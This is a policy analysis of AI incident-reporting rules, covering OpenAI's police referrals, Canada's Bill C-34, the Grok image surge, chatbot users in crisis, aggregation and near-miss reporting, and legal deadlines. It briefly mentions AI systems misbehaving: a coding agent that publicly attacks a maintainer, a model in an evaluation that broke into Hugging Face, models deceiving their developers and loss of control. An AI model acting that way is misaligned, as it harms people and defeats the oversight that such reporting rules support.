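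OpenAI still describes the standard as imminent and credible risk but now applies it more flexibly. O'Leary explained that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, means and timing in the chat. Mental-health and behavioural experts help assess hard cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She said only that the change happened "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer.

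So the same conversations fell below the reporting threshold in 2025 and above it in 2026, although the headline wording barely changed. In practice, the threshold depended on how reviewers interpreted that wording, and outsiders could not see their interpretation.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no baseline, so readers can't tell whether the new criteria tripled the number of referrals or barely changed it. To judge the threshold, they would also need to know how many accounts reviewers considered but did not refer, and have some idea of what the police found. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

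These referrals are separate from OpenAI's handling of police requests for user data. OpenAI's policy (2026) on those requests is to hand over data in response to valid legal process, or if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

Other developers are less open about their thresholds. According to a consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks but has published no threshold for doing so.

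### The objection to a low threshold

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a legal duty to report users. He argues that if the standard is too low, people could face police investigations over things they wrote privately. He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, because e-mail and cloud storage companies hold the same kinds of writing. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says he sees no significant difference between monitoring chatbot conversations and having Google monitor and report on e-mails. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, says mandatory sharing with the police would add to the surveillance concerns that AI companies already raise.

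When very few users are dangerous, even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. An automated filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others. It flags about 5,000 harmless people, so fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged are dangerous. Human reviewers can remove most of the errors, but their task is difficult because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes, people also discuss violence because of the news, fiction, history, politics or their own fear.

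The objection is weaker against a narrow duty. OpenAI was already scanning conversations, and its staff had read these ones, so a duty to refer cases that reviewers judge dangerous would not have required new monitoring in June 2025. However, the duty would give companies a reason to refer doubtful cases to protect themselves, and a company could avoid it by looking less carefully.

### Canada's answer

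Ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February 2026, and the justice minister threatened legislation. The resulting Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, does not require companies to notify the police. It largely follows Geist's March recommendation to make companies disclose their policies.

Operators would have to publish digital safety plans. According to Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026), a plan must set out "the criteria and processes, if any" that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police of content suggesting a risk of death or serious injury. It must also give the number of notifications and their circumstances. The words "if any" mean that a company may have no such process, as long as it discloses that. A statutory review, which Geist says would come after five years, would recommend whether to make notification compulsory. Penalties could reach $10 million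 or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026).

The bill does require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to crisis help from a person if the user expresses an intention to harm themselves or to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* calls this almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The requirement would help much less with a user who presents her plans as fiction, as the killer reportedly learned to do.

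British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants changes to the Criminal Code as well. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

A House of Commons committee was hearing witnesses on the bill in November, and the bill must then pass both the House and the Senate to become law, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026) reports that the minister responsible for the bill told reporters on 1 December that he was open to reasonable amendments.

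Parliament could require an operator to tell the new regulator whenever it learns that a user whom its staff had considered referring to police has gone on to kill or seriously injure someone. This amendment would cover the Tumbler Ridge decision. The plans would miss it because they would count only the warnings a company gave, and in June 2025 OpenAI decided not to give one. The report would come too late for the victims, but it would show the regulator each company's threshold for warning police without giving police the names of innocent users. At present an outside body has to fight for such information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting and that the company is challenging the order.

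## Harms that accumulate and dangers that have not yet caused harm

Almost all of these thresholds apply to one event at a time, and usually only after it has hurt someone. A company may therefore not have to report a product that does a little harm to each of a million people, or a grave danger that it discovers before anyone is hurt.

### Millions of altered photos

Grok is an AI chatbot built into the social network X. From late December 2025, X users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes, and Grok's account posted the result in public. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The New York Times reporters used one AI model to find women in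 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, also counted men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 were sexualised and 101 of those probably showed children. The Center scaled these counts up to 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. Because the sample had only 101 images of children, sampling error alone means the true figure for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

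Neither estimate measured consent, and some people may have asked for altered pictures of themselves. But *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 97.5 per cent of replies calling on Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure covers all requests, not only those for images. Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, so the harm did not come from only a handful of people.

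Whether the images reach a reporting threshold depends on how one counts them. Counting each altered photo as an incident gives about three million incidents, most of which affected one person, while counting the release of the editing feature gives one incident that affected a huge number of people. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents covers all the images in one entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count harm that one model does to many people as an unsettled question.

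Under the European Commission's draft guidance, rights infringements are reportable only when they happen on a large scale, so a provider that counted each sexualised image separately would never have to report any. In California, the method of counting would make no difference, because sexualised images do not fit any of the four reportable categories.

The Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether it submitted a risk report before deploying them, as the Digital Services Act requires. The investigation is not about a missing incident report, and it was still open in early December.

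### People in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis. The last column of the table uses the conversion in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which assumes about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
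| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. OpenAI also accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that its later figures may not be comparable with these.

The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any product with 800 million users will have many users in crisis, and talking to the chatbot may help some of them. To estimate harm, one would need to know how often it answered such people badly. OpenAI reported that its updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65 to 80 per cent less often, but for everyday use it gave only the reduction, not the rate.

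Even a full set of figures would not show an incident, because this kind of harm is ongoing and spread over many people, with no single event that starts or ends it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some risk "only becomes clear over time", with subtle signals spread across many messages. A death would be an event and could be reportable in the EU, but half a million people becoming slightly more deluded would not be an event.

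### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out whether a set of reporting criteria would catch cases like these. They built a framework for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. It is a proposal and has no legal force. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor? If it was not, the assessor discards the incident.
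2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, the assessor discards the incident.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
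5. **Harm.** Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and is it at least Level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Would containing it take international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The possible outcomes are escalating the incident to an international response, sending an alert, or discarding it. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered action and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

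| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with generative AI | Escalate |
| The Pravda network of over 280 websites feeds propaganda into chatbots' training data | Escalate |
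| Researchers get into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI does not warn police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard |

Five of the ten cases were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The framework worked well on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. The results for Grok and for psychological harm are less certain. Neither case reached Level 4 in any single category, but Gomez and colleagues escalated both after grouping the individual harms under the fourth criterion and judging the total to be severe. Escalating them seems right, but the decision came from the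 assessors' judgement and not from the scale.

They also compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and California's law, and blamed four design patterns for missed incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see its weights leave the building but never see what the thief does with them.
- **Assessing each incident alone.** Millions of minor harms never add up to a serious one.
- **Legal tests that a company can't apply to its own data.** The AI Act's rights category is one example. California's numerical limits are easy to apply, but miss moderate harm.
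- **Treating a standing condition as an event.** If the trigger is that harm exists somewhere, it is permanently on and means nothing. If it needs a distinct event, it never goes off.

Gomez and colleagues trace these patterns to missing definitions and data. Setting a threshold for a harm requires defining the harm, and applying that definition requires collecting data.

The test has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. Ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The same team built the framework and scored its results, with no independent list of correct answers. Nearly all the cases were prominent, so the test can't show how many trivial events the framework would escalate. Gomez and colleagues did not report running all ten incidents through each law, so the four patterns they describe in the laws rest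 on reading the text. The paper also misquotes California's weight-theft category as including property damage, which is in the whistleblower definition but not in the reporting duty. The duty is therefore narrower than they describe, which strengthens their complaint about waiting for harm.

### Adding up recurring incidents

The simplest remedy for small repeated harms is an aggregation rule, which adds related events together before a company tests them against the threshold. DORA, the EU law for financial companies, has one. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if:

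- they have happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the ordinary criteria for a major incident.

All but the smallest companies have to check every month for repeated failures with the same cause. The Commission reasons that such failures can point to serious weaknesses in how a company manages risk.

The bank whose fraud-screening model wrongly declined payments from 60,000 of its 800,000 card clients did not have to report the incident, because it met only the downtime threshold. Suppose the same fault returns four months later and affects 25,000 different clients for an hour. The second incident would not be major on its own either. Together, however, the two affected 85,000 clients, or 10.6 per cent, which is over the 10 per cent threshold. They therefore meet two thresholds, clients affected and downtime, and the bank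 has to report them. It would not have to if the fault had returned after seven months.

An aggregation rule can miss harm to third parties, depending on what it adds up. The EU's NIS2 rules for cloud providers, search engines and some other digital businesses (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) use DORA's first two conditions but add up only the company's financial losses. Under these rules, ten outages that each harmed a few patients would still count as ten small incidents.

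It is also hard to say how much DORA's rule on recurring incidents has achieved. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in the law's first year but does not give the number that companies reported only because they recurred.

An aggregation rule would suit the Grok images well, because they had one apparent cause, an editing feature with weak safeguards, and nearly all of them appeared within two weeks. It would suit chatbot users in distress much less well, because a company would struggle to show that thousands of conversations went wrong for the same reason. A company could also define causes narrowly, so that failures in long conversations and failures in Spanish conversations were counted separately. And no company can add up incidents at its competitors. California's law instead requires harm from a catastrophic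 risk to come from "a single incident".

### Monitoring a rate

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, borrowed from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month, so they track losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the reportable event would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

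Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and 0.15 per cent of them, or 150,000, each have a conversation that shows signs of suicidal planning. In 2 per cent of those conversations the chatbot answers in a way clinicians would call harmful, so about 3,000 people get a harmful answer each week. The developer checks a random 10,000 of the 150,000 conversations every week and normally finds about 200 harmful answers. The regulator sets the tolerance at 250 harmful answers per weekly sample.

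An update then raises the harmful share from 2 to 3 per cent, so another 1,500 people a week get harmful answers. The weekly check finds about 300 harmful answers. The developer almost certainly crosses the tolerance in the first week and has to report, although it can't name anyone who has been hurt. If the true rate stayed at 2 per cent, chance would push the count above 250 and cause a false alarm less than once in fifty years.

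In the same example, a tolerance can fail if the developer resets its baseline every month. If the harmful share rises from 2 per cent by 0.1 percentage points a month, the developer may never report anything, even though the rate would double to 4 per cent after 20 months. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline. The rule also needs a tolerance for the number of people harmed, because if the number of users doubles while the rate stays at 2 per cent, twice as many people are harmed without triggering a report.

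Improvements in detection are harder to handle. If the developer improves its search for distressed users, it may find more harmful answers even though the chatbot hasn't changed, and it would have to report an increase caused only by the better search. It could avoid that by running the old and new methods side by side for a few months to see how much of the increase comes from the new method.

A tolerance also makes some harm officially normal. In the example, 156,000 harmful answers a year would never be reportable.

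Regulators need not rely entirely on developers' measurements. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops statistical tests that run continuously on reports from individuals and detect when one group is reporting problems unusually often. Safety monitors already use similar methods for vaccines and medical devices. Reports from people may matter a good deal in AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

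A tolerance on Grok's output would probably have triggered a report quickly. The account's average output rose fourteenfold, from about 35,000 images a day before the surge to about 490,000 during it. X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. By then regulators could see the images, so a report would have added only precise numbers. A report would have been much more useful for Grok's separate app and website, where, as Conger and colleagues noted, users could still make sexual images in private.

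### Yearly counts without a threshold

A law can also avoid setting a threshold by requiring everyone it covers to report a number. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, does this for companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

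The main advantage of this rule is that no operator can decide its number of referral notices is too small to report. But the number is a poor measure of harm. A referral notice means that the chatbot detected a problem and responded, so an operator whose chatbot ignored every suicidal user would report zero. Suppose one operator reports 40,000 notices and another 4,000. The first may have ten times as many users, better detection or more vulnerable customers. Readers can't tell which, because the Act allows the report to include "only the information listed", and the number of users is not on the list.

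An earlier version would have been more useful. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, it would have required operators to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot prompted them, and independent auditors to check the systems. A count of the times a chatbot itself raised suicide comes much closer to measuring harm the product does.

Yearly figures also arrive late. If an update in January 2027 made a chatbot dangerous, the effect would not appear in operators' reported counts until July 2028 or later.

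Still, a weak number specified by law may be better than a free-form report. Very large platforms in the EU have to assess their own systemic risks every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X's three reports never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X could leave Grok out because it chose what to assess.

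### The case for reporting near misses

Counts and tolerances measure harm that is already happening, while near-miss reporting covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Near-miss reporting is appealing mainly because near misses are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. If AI is at all similar, a regulator that receives reports only of harm misses most of the evidence.

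In the Moltbook near miss, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database, where they found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that let software log in to other services. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at Level 2 or 3, but thought it could have reached Level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

One proposal would require reports before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its eventual effects. The theft of a model's weights usually meets all three conditions, because the developer sees the theft and only the victims see what follows. The proposal would make these reports mandatory because the developer has the least to gain from speaking up.

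Almost no AI law currently requires developers to report dangers that have not yet caused harm. Of the incident categories in the state laws, only deception of the developer can apply before anyone is hurt. Other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Would near-miss reports swamp regulators?

One objection to requiring near-miss reports is that there could be too many of them. If a developer had 100 harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, it would file 30,000 near-miss reports a year, about three times as many reports as the US road-safety regulator expects from all makers of automated cars combined. The real number could be much higher, since people constantly try to get dangerous answers out of chatbots. Someone would also have to decide whether each failed attempt was a near miss.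 Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can flood a reporting system with useless reports.

The objection applies mainly to a duty to report every near miss, and is weak against a short list of reportable events. Developers should rarely lose model weights or control of a model, so a duty limited to those events would produce few reports, as the WHO's always-notify list does for smallpox. If it produced thousands, the regulator would certainly want to know. Lawmakers would need to define dangerous help from a model more tightly. They could exclude requests that the model refused, because the safeguard worked, and include only cases in which the model gave substantial help with a weapon but no harm followed for reasons unrelated to the safeguard.

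Companies could report everything else voluntarily. EU aviation law works roughly like this. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which recommends the law as a model, it combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and follows a "just culture" principle, under which people are not punished for honest mistakes.

### Would they discourage testing?

The other objection is that a company that must report any dangers it finds may stop looking for them. California's lawmakers addressed this by exempting from reporting any deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

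That exemption is sensible, but lawmakers should not extend it to everything that happens during a test. An exemption for all tests would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's evaluations but affected an outside company. A better rule would exempt what a model does inside the test environment until its actions reach anyone outside it.

Fear of punishment discourages reporting as well as testing, and several authors want to protect companies that come forward. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American aviation uses limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports.

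The best-known aviation reporting scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. But Wei and Heim describe a similar scheme for American railways that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and they doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little, would be more willing to join one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one refusal would leave a large gap.

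Immunity also has a downside for third parties. If a developer's gross carelessness let thieves steal its model weights, and a prompt report protected the developer from every penalty, the people the thieves later harmed might have nobody to hold responsible. Lawmakers could instead bar regulators from using a company's own near-miss report as evidence against it, but let them act on what they learn from a whistleblower, an audit or a victim.

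## Who must know what, and when the deadline starts

The deadline for reporting an AI incident starts only once a company with a duty to report has enough evidence of it. That evidence is usually spread across several places, so the company often knows only part of what happened, and regulators also need information from whistleblowers and victims.

### What each party can see

Suppose a clinic adds a chatbot built on another company's model to its website. The chatbot tells a woman with kidney disease that she can safely take ibuprofen every day, and three weeks later she is in hospital with kidney failure.

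- **The developer** has the conversation, if it keeps logs, and can search for other people who got the same answer. It doesn't know who she is or whether she took the pills.
- **The clinic**, as deployer, knows her medical history and the instructions it gave the chatbot. It can't see whether other clinics have the same problem.
- **The hospital** sees the kidney failure and probably the ibuprofen, but may never ask who recommended it.
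- **The patient** knows that a chatbot advised her, but probably not which company's model produced the answer.

The state laws place the whole reporting duty on the developer, the party furthest from the injury. This makes sense because only the developer can look across all its customers and change the model. But some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no logs, so it may have nothing to search.

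When a model's weights are stolen, months can pass before anyone connects the theft to the harm it causes. The developer knows about the theft from the start, but people the thieves later hurt may not know that a stolen model was involved. When a hiring system is biased, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and the employer sees the pattern only if it compares rejection rates between groups.

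### The deadlines

A knowledge standard is how sure a company must be that a reportable event has happened for the deadline to start. Reportable events differ from law to law, so the table compares only what starts the deadline and how long the company has to report.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California | "Discovering" the critical safety incident | 15 days |
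| New York | A determination that one occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| All three states, imminent danger | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU, high-risk systems, most serious incidents | Awareness of the incident | 15 days, or at once when a causal link is reasonably likely |
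| EU, high-risk systems, death | Awareness of the incident | 10 days, or at once when the company suspects a causal link |
| EU, high-risk systems, critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of the incident | At once, and within 2 days |
| EU, most advanced general-purpose models, under the Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
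| GDPR | Awareness of the data breach | 72 hours where feasible |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | The company's own decision that the incident is material | 4 business days |

The event that starts a deadline can matter more than the number of hours. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) surveys American cyber rules and lists a 36-hour deadline for banks and a 72-hour one for credit unions. A bank's 36 hours run from its determination that a reportable incident has occurred, while a credit union's 72 hours run from a reasonable belief that one has. If both find the same evidence on a Monday morning, and it is enough for a reasonable belief but the bank takes ten days to make its determination, the credit union must report by Thursday and the bank has until more than a week after that.

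The EU's shortest reporting deadline applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the hiring system that rejected women did so in one country, its provider would have up to 15 days to report, but if it did so in five, the provider would probably have two days to decide whether it had broken equality law. That is one of the hardest questions under the EU's rules, but the provider doesn't have to be right about the law. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, it can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

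For general-purpose models, the fixed deadlines come from the voluntary Code. Article 55 itself requires only a report "without undue delay", so a developer that has not signed the Code has no set number of days in which to report. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to update their first report. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but it could also send two sentences within 72 hours, find the cause a month later and never disclose it. Optional updates are a bad match for such a short deadline, because a report written in three days is likely to contain very little.

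The recipients' deadlines differ too. An EU authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report on a high-risk system. The American state offices must review what developers send but have no deadline for doing so.

### One death on a calendar

The deadlines are easier to compare on a single invented case. It happens in March 2028, when all of these rules should apply.

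A frontier developer with shares on a US exchange sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the EU Act. The developer sold the first copy in January 2028. The software runs on the developer's own frontier model, which people also use in New York and Illinois, and the developer has signed the EU Code. An intruder secretly alters the model's weights. A dispatch centre in Spain then gives low priority to a call about a man's heart attack because of the software's ranking, and he dies.

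| Date in March 2028 | What happens | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | The man dies. The hospital records a heart attack. | |
| Tuesday 7 | The dispatch centre suspects the software and tells the developer. | |
| Monday 13, noon | Engineers find the altered weights. An untouched copy of the model ranks the same call as urgent. They also find that the intruder copied customers' account records, and that the altered model is still ranking calls elsewhere. | |
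| Tuesday 14, noon | | Notice to a police or public safety agency, under all three state laws |
| Thursday 16, noon | | Reports to New York and Illinois; GDPR notification |
| Friday 17 | | EU report on the death |
| Saturday 18 | | EU report on the cybersecurity breach, under the Code |
| Tuesday 21 | Executives decide that the incident is material to investors. | |
| Monday 27 | | Form 8-K |
| Tuesday 28 | | Report to California |

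(EU law extends some deadlines that end at a weekend, which the table ignores. The EU report on the death is also the latest permissible one, since the developer should report as soon as it suspects a link.)

Between 7 and 13 March, the developer knows that a man has died and that its software may be to blame, but no state deadline has started. The death is reportable in the United States only because of the intruder, whom the developer doesn't learn about until the 13th. A badly trained model misjudging a call would not be a critical safety incident. The EU deadline starts on 7 March because one death with a suspected link to the software is enough.

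After the 13th, the company faces deadlines ranging from one day to fifteen for reporting the same facts. The state reports are confidential, so the first mandatory notice the public could read is the one to investors, three weeks after the death. It would describe the effect on the company and might not mention the man.

### Delay by not deciding

If the deadline starts when a company makes a decision, the company can postpone the deadline by putting off the decision. The SEC's Item 1.05 has this weakness. In the example, the executives take eight days to decide. If they had taken eight weeks, the filing would have been due in mid-May.

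The SEC requires a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as deliberately postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. This standard catches obvious stalling, but it is much less useful against a company that keeps investigating, since eight weeks of forensic work might be reasonable.

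New York lawmakers added the word "determination" late. The 2025 bill started the 72-hour deadline when the developer learned of the incident, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The final text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), starts it when the developer determines that an incident occurred "or" learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one did. The second trigger is there to stop a developer from delaying the deadline by postponing its determination. But a developer could argue that "or" lets it meet either deadline. On that reading, if the call-ranking developer had the facts on 13 March and made a formal determination on the 20th, a report on the 23rd would be on time.

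The argument that a developer can always choose the later clock should fail, because the reasonable-belief clock would then matter only when no determination ever came. The office that runs the scheme could settle the point in its rules by requiring a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief or a determination, whichever comes first.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* avoids the problem because reasonable belief is its only trigger. The deadline starts once the developer has learned enough facts to support that belief, even if nobody at the company has concluded that an incident occurred.

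California's "discovering" lies somewhere in between, and the law doesn't define it. A regulator would argue that the developer discovered the incident on 13 March. The developer might reply that it discovered only some altered weights that day, and discovered a critical safety incident on the 20th, when its lawyers matched the facts to the definition. The report would then be due on 4 April instead of 28 March, and a longer legal review could delay it by a month.

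Older rules address two further problems that the AI laws leave open. The first is that a company may fail to notice what it should have noticed. Under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". The second is that a junior employee may know of an incident while managers say they didn't. A medical-device maker generally becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does, so the 30 days start when an engineer or the person answering the phone learns of it.

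None of the three state laws spells out either rule, so a developer that looks less carefully may learn less and report less. The one indirect remedy is that California requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that promised weekly checks for tampering and stopped doing them would break the law even if it never learned of an incident. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can promise less.

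Opponents of an early trigger argue that companies will report things that turn out to be nothing, and that their engineers should spend the first three days fixing the fault. One way to handle this is the GDPR's, under which European regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, and the organisation can then send the details in stages. For AI, the best trigger would probably combine Illinois's reasonable belief standard with HIPAA's reasonable diligence standard and require companies to update their reports, though some officials would spend a few hours on false alarms.

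### What deployers have to do

The developer of the call-ranking system heard about the death on 7 March only because the dispatch centre told it. From December 2027, EU law will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must make the Article 73 report itself.

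The EU deadline starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the dispatch centre had waited until the 13th to tell the provider of its suspicion, the report on the death would have been due on the 17th if the centre's knowledge counted and on the 23rd if it didn't. The phrase most likely covers only deployers that have to report for themselves, because otherwise a provider could miss a deadline it had no way of knowing about.

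The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois place no reporting duty on deployers as such. A developer could write one into its contracts, for example by requiring hospitals to pass on any suspected injury within two days. But it has a reason not to, since each message could start the developer's 72-hour reporting deadline.

American medical-device law gives deployers their own duty to report. A hospital has ten working days to report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI would work well for deployers with trained staff, such as hospitals, banks and emergency services, but badly for a hairdresser with a booking chatbot. It would also not cover people who use a chatbot directly, because there is no deployer to make the report.

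### Reports from the public

Members of the public can also report to the state offices, and California's channel is already running. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a secure portal through which the public and developers can file confidentially.

Anyone can report through the channel, but it's hard to use because the law requires a victim's report to contain the same information as a developer's, including "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". The woman with kidney failure would have to know whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and whether her case fits one of the four categories, which it doesn't. Even in the call-ranking case, the man's family would know that the ambulance was late but not that anyone had altered a model.

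The offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. People who report an incident can't easily find out whether others have had the same experience, because both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), California will instead share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. New York's first annual summary is due in 2028.

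A better form would ask people only for what they know: the product, the date, what it told them or did, and what happened next. The office could work out the legal questions afterwards. It would receive many reports unrelated to catastrophe, but a cluster of late ambulances in cities that use the same software would be worth finding.

### Employees and contractors

Outsiders can often learn what a developer knows only from its employees. California protects those employees from retaliation to different degrees, depending on their job and what they report. The table follows the interpretation in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

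| Who goes to the Attorney General | The developer missed a reporting deadline | The developer has broken no law, but its model poses a grave danger |
|---|---|---|
| An employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected, if the danger is a catastrophic risk |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| A contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee | Not protected, with the same exception |

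The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, not proof. If an engineer at the call-ranking company knew on 13 March that someone had tampered with the weights, and on the 29th had good reason to think that nobody had told California, she could safely report both the incident and the missed deadline.

An employee may struggle to know whether the company has reported, because the reports are confidential. The Institute for Law & AI sees an advantage to this in a similar case. The rule encourages openness inside the company, because staff have less reason to go to the Attorney General if the developer tells them when it has filed.

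The protection for warnings is much narrower. It does not cover an employee who fears that a model will cause 49 deaths, because that falls short of a catastrophic risk. It is also unclear exactly which employees count as responsible for critical safety incidents. Read broadly, the group includes everyone in information security, but read narrowly, it might be only a few people on the safety team.

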